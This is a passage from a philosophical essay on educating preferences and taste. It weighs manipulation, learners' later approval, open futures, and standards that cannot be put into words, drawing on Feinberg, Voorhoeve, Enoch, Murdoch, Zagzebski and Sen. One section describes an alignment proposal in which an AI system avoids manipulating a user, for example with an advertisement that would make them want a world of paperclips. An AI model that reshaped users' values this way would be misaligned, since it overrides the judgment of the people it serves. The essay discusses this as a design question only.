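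Emotions are harder to assess. Noggle's ideal is that a feeling should make something seem as important as it is, but he admits that we have no procedure for deciding what is relevant or which emotion is appropriate. In Hansel's case, the couple's agreement to take turns settles how much his wish for Chinese food should count, but there is no such agreement about how much a boy should mind disappointing his music teacher. A vivid speech about starving children is moral persuasion if their suffering matters as much as the speaker implies, but a listener who thought that distant strangers hardly mattered would call it manipulation. To decide between them, we have to judge how much the suffering matters, and we can't do that by rules of reasoning alone. If we follow Noggle and consult only the speaker's opinion, we have to clear the sincere racist of manipulation.

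Teachers also have to select which truths to point out. The encyclopedia entry notes that accurate nutrition labels may nudge shoppers to choose food for their health rather than for its taste. Similarly, everything the listening tutor points out may really be in the score, but she could have spent the two years on Telemann or Duke Ellington instead. Logic doesn't determine which truths are worth a teenager's time, so she needs some view about what is worth loving, and she may be wrong.

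Being wrong about that would not make her a manipulator, just as having an out-of-date list of county towns did not make the teacher one. So we need a standard of the good to decide whether her lessons were worth giving, but usually not to decide whether they were honest.

Small children are the main exception. We can ask whether a tutor is working with or against a fourteen-year-old's beliefs and commitments, but the girl with the crayons has very few. Her father smiles when she shares and frowns when she doesn't, long before she could follow an argument, and on several of these theories that is pressure. If it is not manipulation, or is harmless manipulation, something about sharing has to explain why. Perhaps sharing really is good, or people who live together need the habit, or she will be glad one day that he taught her.

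## Can the learner's own later approval be the standard?

The girl who learns to share her crayons may well be glad of it when she is thirty. Many parents would offer that as their whole defence, and it is attractive because it assumes so little. Her father only has to predict what his daughter will say, without showing that sharing is good whatever anyone thinks. She may prove him wrong, so her *endorsement*, meaning her approval on reflection of a preference or of how she came to have it, is external to his will. Since the judgement is still her own, nobody measures her life by an ideal she rejects.

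A learner's later disapproval exposes some bad teaching. If the affection tutor's pupil says at twenty-five that he loves Bach and wishes he had never met her, that counts against her methods. Approval is harder to interpret, because a pupil who has learned mainly to please adults may be grateful for everything, and one who has learned to listen critically may find fault with his own lessons.

### Two trainings that both pass

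Suppose a school can give a pupil either of two trainings. Training A would make the pupil love Bach and find jazz shapeless, while training B would make the pupil love jazz and find Bach stiff. Afterwards, the pupil rates the results of both trainings out of ten.

| Who gives the rating | Result of A | Result of B |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil after training A | 9 | 3 |
| The pupil after training B | 3 | 9 |

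If a school chose A and then asked the pupil, the pupil would rate A 9 and B 3, and the school would conclude that it had chosen well. If it had chosen B, the scores would be reversed. So the school can't use the pupil's later approval to decide between them. Comparing how strongly the two sets of pupils approve wouldn't help either. If B's teachers added an hour a day of chanting about the greatness of jazz, their pupils might give B a 10, and B would win because of the chanting.

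Real ratings need not be symmetrical like this. If pupils trained in B gave A an 8 and B a 6, while those trained in A still gave A a 9 and B a 3, both groups would prefer A, and the pupils trained in B would do so despite their teachers' influence. That would be decent evidence for A. But it requires ratings from both groups, and a parent with one child will hear from only one.

The same problem affects a well-known defence of nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word, held that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2019 paper that takes its title from that phrase, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul considered nudges that change the people who will judge them. For example, one canteen might put lentils at the front of the counter and another might put chops there. After a year, the regulars at each might prefer what they have been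 eating and say that the arrangement suits them. Their approval would pass Williams's test for power, since nobody coerced them. But the managers couldn't use it to decide what to put at the front, because the arrangement produced it.

### Leaving the future open

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. He hoped that parents could leave the grown child free to decide for herself, and so avoid having to predict what she would approve of. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), he thought that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can use them. She cannot yet walk wherever she likes, but anyone who cut off her legs now would violate her right to do so later. Feinberg wanted courts to protect such rights, even against parents, and to send children into the adult world with as many opportunities as possible.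 He discussed the Amish parents in Wisconsin who in 1972 won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

By Feinberg's standard, trainings A and B both do badly, since each leaves its pupil unable to enjoy half of what he might have enjoyed. A school that taught some Bach and some jazz would do better. That is sensible, but no upbringing keeps every option open. A child who doesn't start ballet young will probably never dance it professionally, and time spent on ballet can't be spent on the violin. Parents therefore have to decide which options matter, and counting them isn't enough. *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice* (Zwarthoed, 2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought a choice among many similar houses less meaningful than a choice between a city apartment and a country cottage. Few people would disagree about the houses,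 but it is harder to say whether Bach and jazz are two options or one without some view of what people gain from each.

Feinberg noticed a deeper difficulty. What is good for the grown child depends on her interests, which her parents help to create, so they can't find out what is good for her before deciding which interests to create. He answered that no child starts out blank, and that parents should strengthen the natural tendencies she already has. This settles some cases. A boy who hums all day and hates running should probably have music lessons rather than football practice. But it doesn't settle the choice between A and B for a pupil with a good ear whose tendencies favor neither. Parents also shouldn't strengthen every natural tendency, since some children naturally tend to hit others.

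### The refrigerator's hum

If approval is so easy to produce, we might ask instead whether people get what they want. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that we can satisfy people's preferences either by changing the world to fit them or by changing the preferences to fit the world. She thinks it is sometimes right to change the preferences. For example, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star, but she has a terrible voice that lessons can't fix. Her parents might do well to interest her in painting or punk.

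But if satisfied preferences are all that counts, we should go much further. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will strongly want it to have died on a Tuesday. By this reasoning, instead of teaching her pupil to love Bach, a music tutor should train him to love the hum of the refrigerator, which he can hear free at any hour.

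Ann may object that she doesn't want anyone to tamper with her ambitions. Zinke replies that the machine can change that wish first, and then nothing it does will go against any wish she still has. This is a problem for endorsement too, because people endorse their preferences by wanting to have them, and the machine can supply that want. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when we can't satisfy them. The rule matches most people's intuitions about Ann and about the machine. But someone who values only satisfied preferences has no reason to adopt it, and Zinke suspects the real reason for it is that we value people's autonomy.

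Zwarthoed applies the problem to whole generations. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, one generation could use up most of the world's resources and teach the next to want very little. She calls a preference cheap if it takes few resources to satisfy, and she argues that cheap preferences need not be worthless, since watching a sunset uses up nothing. She thinks parents should encourage them, because no upbringing is neutral about consumption and children who learn nothing else will learn from advertisements to be consumers. She quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who sets an example by wearing a watch that his children would never wear.

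Zwarthoed worries about how parents might teach frugality, because conditioning would produce cheap preferences more reliably than an education that teaches children to question their habits. One could object that people live better when they endorse their way of life, but Zwarthoed notes that a skilful enough conditioner might instil a "pseudo-endorsement" too. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin required genuine endorsement, meaning that whatever produced it must not have weakened the person's ability to judge her preferences critically. To explain why this should matter to someone who cares only about satisfaction, Zwarthoed imagines people brought up to find meat shameful, whose metabolism later stops coping with plant protein. If they can't question what they learned, they will go on eating food that does them little good. Children also pick up religious and sexual attitudes that may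 not suit them, and a child who can question those can question her frugality too. Zwarthoed concludes that parents should teach frugality together with the ability to reject it, and leave enough resources for children who do.

This is persuasive as practical advice, but it depends on people having bodies and personalities that some upbringings don't fit. If conditioning could adjust those too, someone who takes satisfaction as the standard would have no objection left.

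### The artist and the banker

The philosopher Richard Arneson defended a more careful version of the view, in which a person's welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have for herself after thinking calmly, with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve objects that even these preferences can change, and that people care about which preferences they have.

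Voorhoeve's example is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker who loves banking and sees nothing in art. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0 (the worst in the person's own opinion) to 1 (the best). The artist gives his present life 0.8, which means he would be as willing to live it as to take a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of artistic success and a 20 per cent chance of the worst life he can imagine, in which he struggles on as an artist with a banker's tastes. He gives the contented banker's life 0.3, while the banker he would become gives it 1.

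If we judge each life by the preferences the artist would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his present wish not to become a banker. If we judge by his present preferences, business school lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But years later we would have to tell a happy banker that he would be better off as an artist again, because of values he no longer holds. Voorhoeve also tries weighting each set of preferences by how long the person holds it. Suppose the man is an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten. Evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for the banker, even though he could see no point in them.

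Voorhoeve stipulates that the artist changes without being tricked or coerced, perhaps through new friends or the passage of time, and that neither the artist nor the banker minds how it happens. Better information and fairer methods of influence would therefore not remove the difficulty. It arises only when people change their minds about what they want to want. A hedonist who used to want fish on her birthday and now wants steak presents no problem, because she has always wanted the more pleasant dinner. People who love Bach are usually more like the artist, because they want to go on loving Bach.

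Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, and developing one's abilities. He would add whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. The list is external to any one learner or teacher, though not to human attitudes in general. A school could use it to justify teaching music rather than nothing, but not to choose between A and B. Arneson seems to have moved in a similar direction, since Zwarthoed counts him among those who would require preferences to fit some objective theory of well-being.

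### When approval shows how deep the damage goes

Voorhoeve sets aside preferences shaped by oppression, which are the subject of Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). Enoch describes a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, approves of preferring it, and has no conflicting wish. If we consult only her, we have to conclude that the preference is fully her own. Enoch thinks her wholehearted approval may instead show how deep the oppression goes.

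Enoch also rejects the claim that the preference can't be hers because it is so bad for her. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, in a society that didn't expect it, and that choice could be her own. We might also use unjust means to give someone better preferences, as the headmaster did with his forged letter, and those preferences would be less fully their own.

Enoch proposes that a preference is less autonomous when an injustice to the person who holds it has shaped it in the right sort of way. If someone kidnaps you and locks you in a room with a piano for years, you may come out loving the piano, and Enoch doesn't think the crime makes that love any less yours. The injustice explains why you were in the room, but it has little to do with why you love the piano. The hungry woman, by contrast, has internalized the customs that wrong her.

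He contrasts her with a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law isn't odd if she always had it. But suppose she now believes she would choose philosophy even if she could compose. She may be fooling herself a little, because learning that she couldn't compose gave her no evidence about which life is better. Still, nobody wronged her, so by Enoch's criterion the preference is no less her own.

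Enoch allows that a person can later make even an unjustly formed preference her own. Perhaps she has to understand how she acquired it and then endorse it from motives that don't come from the injustice. The affection tutor's pupil could do this with a preference for Bach. Later approval then has authority, but only after we have used some idea of justice, external to the learner, to decide which approvals count. The school also can't use that idea to choose between A and B if both trainings treat pupils fairly.

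### Approving the method, and approving in advance

Perhaps pupils should have to approve of the teaching as well as of what they came to love. The paid tutor would fail this test if her pupil ever learned about the label's money. The philosopher John Christman once proposed a similar test for preferences in general. In Enoch's summary, a preference passes if the person would have endorsed its causes had she reflected on them. But schools also teach attitudes to schooling. Men whose schoolmasters beat them have often said that it did them good. Pupils may come to admire whichever training they had, whether for the strictness of A or the freedom of B. Enoch's hungry woman might approve of her own upbringing and give her daughters the same one.

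Approval in advance avoids this, because the teaching can't yet have produced it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes remarks that we should ideally judge an influence beforehand, since a brainwashed person is by definition happy with the result. Requiring prior approval protects adults who know roughly what they are agreeing to. It is less useful for a fourteen-year-old who would refuse both A and B, and no use for a two-year-old. Paul has argued that even thoughtful adults can't know what some experiences, such as becoming a parent, will be like for them until they have had them. Another drawback is that the artist could block a change he would later be very glad of.

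A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a way to approve of a change without knowing where it will lead. We normally trust our future opinions more than our present ones because we expect to have learned something. There are exceptions, since we expect to forget what we had for lunch and don't trust the opinions we will have when drunk. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if we would defer to the later opinion. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Similarly, the artist might be willing to become a banker through argument and experience, but not through flattery.

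Asking the learner to approve of the method is better than asking him to approve of the result, since he can judge a method without guessing how it will change him. But he has to recognise good ways of changing his mind, and he learned to do that from somebody. The commenter doesn't define the difference between legitimate and illegitimate changes, and expects it to be as complicated as human values.

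### Asking every possible later self

A later self may favour the training that produced it, so we might instead consult all the selves a learner could become. Another comment on Byrnes's post describes such a proposal, from a report by the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems trustworthy. An AI system would take an action only if the user's possible future selves liked it on the whole, including the selves who would exist if the system did something else. Suppose the system could show you an advertisement so persuasive that you would want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would be delighted. But most of your possible selves would never have seen it, and almost all of them would hate that world, so the system would not show you the advertisement.

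The commenter then gives a numerical example about how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs, adapted here to Bach and jazz. The pupil starts at 0, with positive numbers for a leaning towards Bach and negative numbers for a leaning towards jazz. He has a series of experiences, and experience number *t* moves him by 1/2^*t* in one direction or the other. The first moves him by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/8, so the whole series can never move him by more than 1. After two experiences he will be at +3/4, +1/4, −1/4 or −3/4. If both directions are equally likely at every step, these four positions are equally likely and their average is 0. Further experiences spread his possible positions evenly between −1 and +1, and the average stays at 0.

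A teacher who had to act on the average view could not steer the pupil by choosing the order of his experiences. This is a useful safeguard, because the order strongly affects what the actual pupil comes to prefer. If his first experience favours Bach, he will never again lean towards jazz, because all his later experiences together add up to at most 1/2.

However, the average stays at 0 only because we gave the two directions equal weight. If each experience has a probability *p* of favouring Bach, the average moves towards 2*p* − 1, which is +1/2 when *p* is three quarters.

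The weights matter even more in the commenter's next case, where one big experience would move the pupil by 1 towards Bach and nothing would move him towards jazz. If we give equal weight to the selves who have the experience and the selves who never do, the average is 0.5. The commenter suggests that the experience might deserve less weight if only something very odd would bring it about, and more if only something very odd would prevent it. We might then set the weight at 0.9 for a child in Leipzig, where Bach worked for decades, and at 0.1 for a child on a remote island. The averages would also be 0.9 and 0.1, and the difference between them would reflect only where each child lived.

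For trainings A and B, this choice determines which one rates higher. If *w* is the weight we give to selves from training A, the average rating is 3 + 6*w* for A and 9 − 6*w* for B. A has the higher average if *w* is more than one half, and B does if it is less.

In the proposal, the learner weights her possible selves by whatever method she would be comfortable using to delegate decisions to them. She may ignore selves who hold crazy beliefs or have been through something clearly not fine. An adult could probably do this well enough to exclude the self who saw the paperclip advertisement, but she would have to use the values she already has, many of which came from her first teachers. A six-year-old would need someone to choose the weights for her, and a tutor devoted to Bach might decide that a self who loved jazz had been through something that was not fine. The tutor and her critics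 couldn't resolve their disagreement by polling the possible selves, because they would need the weights to count the votes.

Another commenter accepts that we need values to decide which selves should help define our values. The commenter thinks we could settle both questions by adjusting each answer to fit the other until neither changed. That might work, but it could produce more than one stable answer. A family of Bach lovers and a family of jazz lovers might each reach one and still disagree.

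### Wanting what one only half understands

These tests all rely on the learner's judgment before or after the lessons. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes aspirants, who are still trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A woman might enrol in an opera course because she senses that she is missing something, though she couldn't say exactly what unless she already loved opera. If she only wanted to impress her colleagues, she could explain her aim fully, and Callard would call her ambitious instead. The aspirant acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. These draw on things she can already appreciate, such as a good tune or a friend's enthusiasm, and stand in for a better reason that she expects to understand later.

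On this account, the aspirant defers to her later self because she expects that self to understand opera better, not merely because that self will be pleased. She can also notice if she isn't making progress. Voorhoeve's artist, by contrast, thinks the banker's life is a poor one and expects business school to change his mind, but he doesn't suspect that he is missing something in banking.

Even if opera were worthless, the woman could still seem to grasp a little more each month and end up pitying her former self, as the bandits' boy felt that he had found out for himself how right his elders were. Callard's account therefore explains how someone can reasonably pursue a value she only half grasps, provided that the value exists. Callard assumes here that it does, as she did in her essay on liberal education. It need not be the kind of value Lewis believed in, since the practice of opera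 might supply it.

Callard's account also suggests that the school could give the Bach lover the jazz training as well. Perhaps Bach and jazz both reward attention, and each rating of 3 shows only what the pupil has not learned to hear. If his 3 rose to an 8 as he learned to follow an improvisation, he might well say that he had been mistaken about jazz. A sceptic would answer that the second training had worked on him just as the first did. That answer would be less convincing if the pupil still heard everything he used to hear in Bach and could point out to both sets of teachers what they were missing.

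## Can a standard that cannot be put into words still measure anything?

A pupil who has learned to hear both Bach and jazz may be sure that one fugue is better than another without being able to say why. People often judge by standards they can't state. Most English speakers know that "a red big balloon" sounds wrong, but few could state the rule of adjective order it breaks. A linguist can state that rule, but nobody could ever fully state an ineffable standard.

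A standard has to rank preferences, allow for error and guide correction, and none of these obviously requires words. But philosophers have meant at least four things by saying that a standard can't be put into words. It may be *indefinable*, meaning we can name it but can't say what it consists in. It may be *uncodifiable*, meaning no set of rules gives all its verdicts. It may be *inexhaustible*, meaning we can always learn more about it. Or it may be *inexpressible*, meaning we can't say anything true about it at all.

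| If musical goodness is | Nobody can | The listening tutor can still |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinable | Say what it consists in | Call one fugue better than another, and perhaps give exact rules for telling |
| Uncodifiable | Write rules that judge every fugue correctly | Go through examples and say what matters in each |
| Inexhaustible | Finish learning what it is | Explain what she hears now that she used to miss |
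| Inexpressible | Say anything true about it | Play the fugue |

People can measure things by a standard they cannot define. If goodness were a simple quality that only pleasure had, nobody could define goodness, but we could still rank everything by the rule "more pleasure is better." A definition is also not always enough to measure with. "Giving people what they are due" may be a good definition of justice, but a judge who knows it still has to work out what each person is due.

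### Moore's yellow

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that "good" is indefinable. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether a particular pleasure is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought every other definition would fail in the same way. He compared good to yellow. A physicist can describe the light that makes us see yellow, but no description will tell a person who has never seen the colour what it looks like.

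Moore ranked goods without defining "good", much as we can rank yellows without defining the colour. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and he thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. His standard also allows for error, because approving of something does not make it good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains, he objected that if "good" only reported the speaker's approval, you could call a thing good, I could call it bad, and we would both be right.

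Judgments about what is good are harder to correct than judgments about colour. If two people disagree about whether a scarf is yellow, they can take it to the window, ask other people or test each other for colour blindness. When Moore's friends disagreed about what was good, they had only his gasps and Lytton Strachey's silences to go by. Late in life Moore himself wavered, which people judging the colour of a lemon don't usually do. According to the encyclopedia entry, he conceded that Charles Stevenson's view, that moral judgments express attitudes, had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon changed his mind back, and said he couldn't imagine what had induced him to consider giving up his view.

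A standard that cannot be defined can still guide correction if people have enough ways to check their judgments. Yellow, for example, cannot be defined, but people settle disputes about it every day because they can check what they see in several ways. Moore's friends had trouble because they had too few such checks, not because they lacked a definition.

### Kindness without a rulebook

McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that no rulebook could contain what a kind person knows. Suppose you are about to leave for a party when you learn that a friend is in trouble and would welcome your company. A kind person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and skips the party. We might write down the rule "comfort friends who are in trouble", but sometimes comforting one person would violate another's rights, and then a kind person has to see that the rights matter more. We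 could add an exception, but McDowell thinks that however carefully we drafted the code, we would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically struck us as wrong. This could happen without our changing our minds about kindness, because the code had never fully captured what we thought.

People still manage to teach kindness. A parent shows a child what to do in a few cases, talks a little about why, and in effect says "and so on". The child then copes with new cases. McDowell argues that this would be even more remarkable if the child had worked out a hidden formula from the examples, since the child would have had to guess a formula that the parent can't state.

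McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to answer the objection that without a rule, nothing determines what "and so on" means. On that objection, the child who goes on correctly and the child who goes on wrongly are merely doing different things. In the example, a pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is carrying on as before. If we repeat the rule, he may misunderstand the repetition too. We can use even "add 2" only because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, so if relying on that sense disqualified kindness as a standard, it would also disqualify arithmetic.

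This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only rules can make a judgment correct, but it doesn't show that every dispute about kindness has a correct answer. McDowell admits in a footnote that mathematics has no hard cases, meaning disagreements that argument can't resolve. In disputes about ethics and taste, people often end by asking "Don't you see?", and often the other person still doesn't see it, as Kant had already noticed about beauty.

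A standard that cannot be codified can still rank the friend above the party. It also allows for error, because selfish fantasy can distort what we see. And it can guide correction. When "Don't you see?" fails, we can describe the case again from another angle or explain what the concept of kindness is for. These arguments do not compel agreement as a proof does, but they sometimes succeed.

The bandits' boy, too, learned to humiliate strangers from examples followed by "and so on." In another footnote, McDowell leaves open whether a whole moral outlook could be wrong. So his argument supports a standard external to the learner and the teacher, but he takes no position on whether it is also external to their culture.

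### The mother who looked again

Iris Murdoch, the British novelist and philosopher, described someone improving her judgment without a formula. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a mother, M, thinks her son's wife, D, is good-hearted but silly, vulgar, pert and tiresomely juvenile. M behaves so well that nobody could guess her opinion. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so that any change happens only in M's mind (reprinted in Women in Parenthesis, 2017). M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and she resolves to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified.

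M ranked her two views of the same woman and concluded that the first was mistaken. She couldn't define justice, but she could list the faults that might be making her unjust, and she used this list as a guide. She could work on correcting those faults without already knowing what a just view of the woman would be.

Murdoch concedes that some people would say M was deluding herself. M would be happier believing that her son had married well, so her new view may be as self-serving as the old one. One test is whether her method can also produce unwelcome results. Another mother, charmed by her son-in-law, might remind herself that she enjoys his flattery, look again, and notice how often he belittles her daughter. She would have criticised herself just as M did and reached a harsher verdict. If looking again only ever made people kinder, we would suspect that the wish to be kind was producing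 the result.

Murdoch thought that M could go on seeing D more justly without ever finishing. Mac Cumhaill, in *Getting the measure of Murdoch’s Good*, explains that for Murdoch even our concepts deepen in this way. At forty we have a different idea of courage from the one we had at twenty, and an act that once looked brave may now look foolhardy. Murdoch says the same of colours, since a great painter spends a lifetime learning the red that a child knows from buses and postboxes. Her explanation of why we can't define goodness therefore differs from Moore's. The Dorsey Post's *Magnetic and inexhaustible reality*, a commentary on Murdoch and painting, quotes her remark that good is indefinable because of the "infinite difficulty" of apprehending it.

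But a change in someone's concept of courage need not be an improvement. A man who has simply grown timid may also look back on his youthful bravery as foolhardy, and he will feel that he understands courage better. To tell him from someone who has grown wiser, we would have to look at how he acts in danger, such as when a neighbour's house is on fire.

### Is there a perfect fugue?

Murdoch thought an idea of perfection guides these improvements. *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science* (Gomes, 2026) concludes that, on Murdoch's considered view, we see other things in the light of the Good but not the Good itself. On this view, nobody can say in advance how the ideal will apply to those things. Mac Cumhaill quotes Murdoch's claim that we can come to see that one thing is really better than another without having the idea of perfection "taped".

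Mason and Dougherty, in *Murdoch's Ontological Argument*, reconstruct Murdoch's reasons for thinking such a standard exists. On their reading, we notice degrees of goodness in everything we do, and we can ask how even the best imperfect thing might have been better. So the scale points beyond all imperfect things to perfection. They stress that this perfection is a standard, not a perfect object that exists somewhere.

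The last step is doubtful. There is no largest whole number, yet we can tell that 12 is more than 7. Murdoch might answer that 7 is not a failed attempt at 8, whereas a pianist whose trill comes out uneven hears it as falling short. That is true, but it may fall short only of an even trill. When she can play an even one, she may hear that it lacks shape, and so on for as long as she plays. This would make the standard inexhaustible without requiring a perfect trill.

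Murdoch was describing an experience that she expected readers to recognise. Gomes notes that she wasn't trying to refute a determined sceptic, and neither was Kant when he appealed to our ordinary awareness of the moral law. Most musicians probably recognise the experience Murdoch described. They can use an inexhaustible standard to rank performances and to find and correct mistakes, whether or not the scale has a top.

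### Beyond being

In a 1929 lecture on ethics in Cambridge, Wittgenstein imagined a man who is told that he plays tennis badly. The man can answer that he knows and doesn't want to play any better, and nobody will argue. But if he tells an outrageous lie, is told that he is behaving like a beast, and answers that he knows and doesn't want to behave any better, we will say that he *ought* to want to.

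Anyone who educates preferences seems to need this kind of "ought". Wittgenstein thought that no words could express it. He argued that a book containing every fact in the world, including every fact about what people feel, would not contain a single judgment of absolute value. He concluded that attempts to make such judgments always end in nonsense, though he said he deeply respected the tendency behind them.

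If he was right, we can't use absolute value to rank anything. "Bach's music comes nearer to it than Telemann's" would be a claim about the standard, and he held that every such claim is nonsense, so nobody could be mistaken about the ranking. The tutor could still play a fugue and hope that it moved her pupil, but the pupil would not be mistaken if it left him cold.

Plato also seems to have thought the highest standard inexpressible. In the *Republic*, Socrates declines to say what the Good is, compares it to the sun, which lets us see everything else, and calls it "beyond being". But Plato expects the city's future rulers to see the Good at about the age of fifty and use it as a pattern for governing. He also says that people who can't give an account of the Good, and defend it against objections, don't know it. So it must be possible to express the Good, even if very few people ever do.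 McDowell suggests that Plato's Forms are partly a response to the lack of rules. When we can't formulate what people have learned, we naturally say that they have *seen* something, and Plato places the Good so far away because it is so hard to see clearly. On this reading, Plato's Good is a standard like Murdoch's.

The Tao that C. S. Lewis defends can be put into words. His appendix arranges its precepts under eight headings, including duties to parents, good faith and mercy, though he doesn't try to prove them. He describes the Chinese Tao differently, as "the reality beyond all predicates", an abyss that existed before the Creator. Nothing beyond all predicates could be just or merciful, since those are predicates.

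The Tao probably can't be codified either, because Lewis says that its duties limit one another. A man has a special duty to his kin, but justice limits what he may do for them. No precept in the appendix specifies exactly how far a father may go to get his son a job. Lewis relies on trained judgment for that, as McDowell does. Lewis needs only the precepts and this judgment to rank and correct preferences, so he could stop describing the Tao as an abyss without weakening it as a standard.

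### People like that

We can use a standard without being able to state it, by pointing to samples. People recognised gold for thousands of years before chemists could say what it was. They could have explained the word by holding up a gold ring and saying "stuff like that". They sometimes mistook pyrite for gold, and they were wrong even then, because pyrite was not the same stuff as the ring.

Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010) builds a moral theory on this idea, with admirable people as the samples, so that good people are people like *that*. In *Virtue Theory and Exemplars*, she says that we identify them through admiration rather than description, and then learn what the virtues are by studying them, much as scientists discovered that water is H2O. One of her exemplars is Leopold Socha, a sewer worker in Lwów who hid a group of Jews in the sewers during the German occupation.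 He did it for money at first, but continued after theirs ran out. We can admire Socha before we know whether we admire his courage, his loyalty or the way he changed.

The comparison with water also weakens Moore's argument. In 1750, someone who understood the word "water" could have questioned a suggestion that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. So even if we can always ask whether pleasure is good, goodness might still turn out to be pleasure, or something else we could discover by investigation.

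In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) also wants her theory to be useful in moral education, because people want to resemble those they admire. This approach would work for the girl with the crayons, who can admire a generous aunt long before she can say what generosity is.

But people can admire the wrong person. In her 2017 book on exemplars, Zagzebski included Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020 an inquiry for L'Arche reported that he had sexually abused at least six women. *Moral Exemplarity* (2024), an article on the trouble with Zagzebski's theory, notes that many critics have found problems with the central role she gives to admiration.

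Zagzebski has a reasonable answer, since she relies on admiration that survives reflection. Most of Vanier's admirers stopped admiring him when they learned what he had done, just as prospectors threw away pyrite when it failed a test. The bandits' boy is a harder case. He admires whoever humiliates strangers most inventively, knows exactly what that man does, and admires him more the more he reflects with his friends. Nitric acid reacts with pyrite but not with gold, no matter who does the test. We have no such test for admiration, so we would have to tell the boy what is wrong with his hero, and that takes some knowledge of goodness beyond the ability to point to examples of it.

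The samples may also turn out to have less in common than we thought. People thought jade was one kind of stone until nineteenth-century chemists found that it was two minerals. If Socha, Confucius and a patient nurse are like jade, "people like that" will refer to several kinds of goodness, and we won't be able to rank them by pointing.

A pupil who has the right exemplar still has to know what to imitate. Mac Cumhaill quotes Murdoch's question to a philosopher who said that to copy a right action is to act rightly: "What is the form that I am supposed to copy?" Nobody becomes a great writer by copying Shakespeare. A young composer who admires Bach could copy his counterpoint, his working hours or his clothes, and he can't learn from Bach's example alone which of these matters.

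### Two mountains

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered another way to manage without fully stating the standard. In a lecture called *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) recalled his friend Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist who fought injustice all his life and never theorised about justice. In his 2009 book of the same title, Sen argued that reformers don't need a picture of the perfectly just society. Being certain that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, and telling someone that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help them choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

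Sen argues that we can't always rank things by how closely they resemble the best one. Someone who likes red wine better than white may still prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture resembles red wine more than white wine does. *Sen's Modest Justice* supposes, as a political example, that ideal justice requires a global state. Even if we knew this, we wouldn't know whether two countries should merge their armies or their courts first.

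If Sen is right, the tutor can know that one fugue is better than another without knowing what perfect music would be like. This helps anyone who accepts Murdoch's account of improvement but doubts her argument for perfection.

However, we can compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley only because we know what height is. Sen has shown that we can compare them without identifying the highest mountain, but if a standard can't be defined, we seem to lack the equivalent of height. A defender could reply that people compared heights long before they had units or a definition. Two children can stand back to back, and a climber on one peak can look along a level to see whether the next peak is higher. But somebody else can repeat these comparisons and get the same answer. People can repeat a comparison of two fugues only by listening, and they may not agree.

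Comparisons also don't tell us how far to go. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, asks whether it matters that anything is just or unjust, or only that some things are juster than others. A tutor who can rank two dull fugues still has to decide whether the better one is worth a month of a teenager's time. Always choosing the next small improvement may also keep a pupil from a larger one. A pupil who plays salon waltzes better every week might do better to start on something harder and play badly for a while. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that Sen was wrong to call theories of perfect justice redundant, but right that political philosophers should spend more of their effort on comparisons. That division seems fair for music too. The tutor will sometimes need an idea of where the lessons are going, but she can do most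 of her correcting by comparing one phrase with another.

### The diary and the morning paper

Moore, McDowell, Murdoch, Zagzebski and Sen all allow that someone may judge correctly without being able to explain why. In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what "correctly" could mean in such a case. A man keeps a diary of a certain sensation, writing "S" on every day that he has it. He can't define "S", and nothing outward accompanies the sensation, so he concentrates on it and tries to remember which one it is. When he writes "S" again a week later, he can't check whether the sensation is the same, because he has only his impression that it is. Whatever seems right to him is right, Wittgenstein wrote, and that means only that "here we can't talk about 'right'." A few sections later he compared a man who consults only his own memory to someone who buys several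 copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true.

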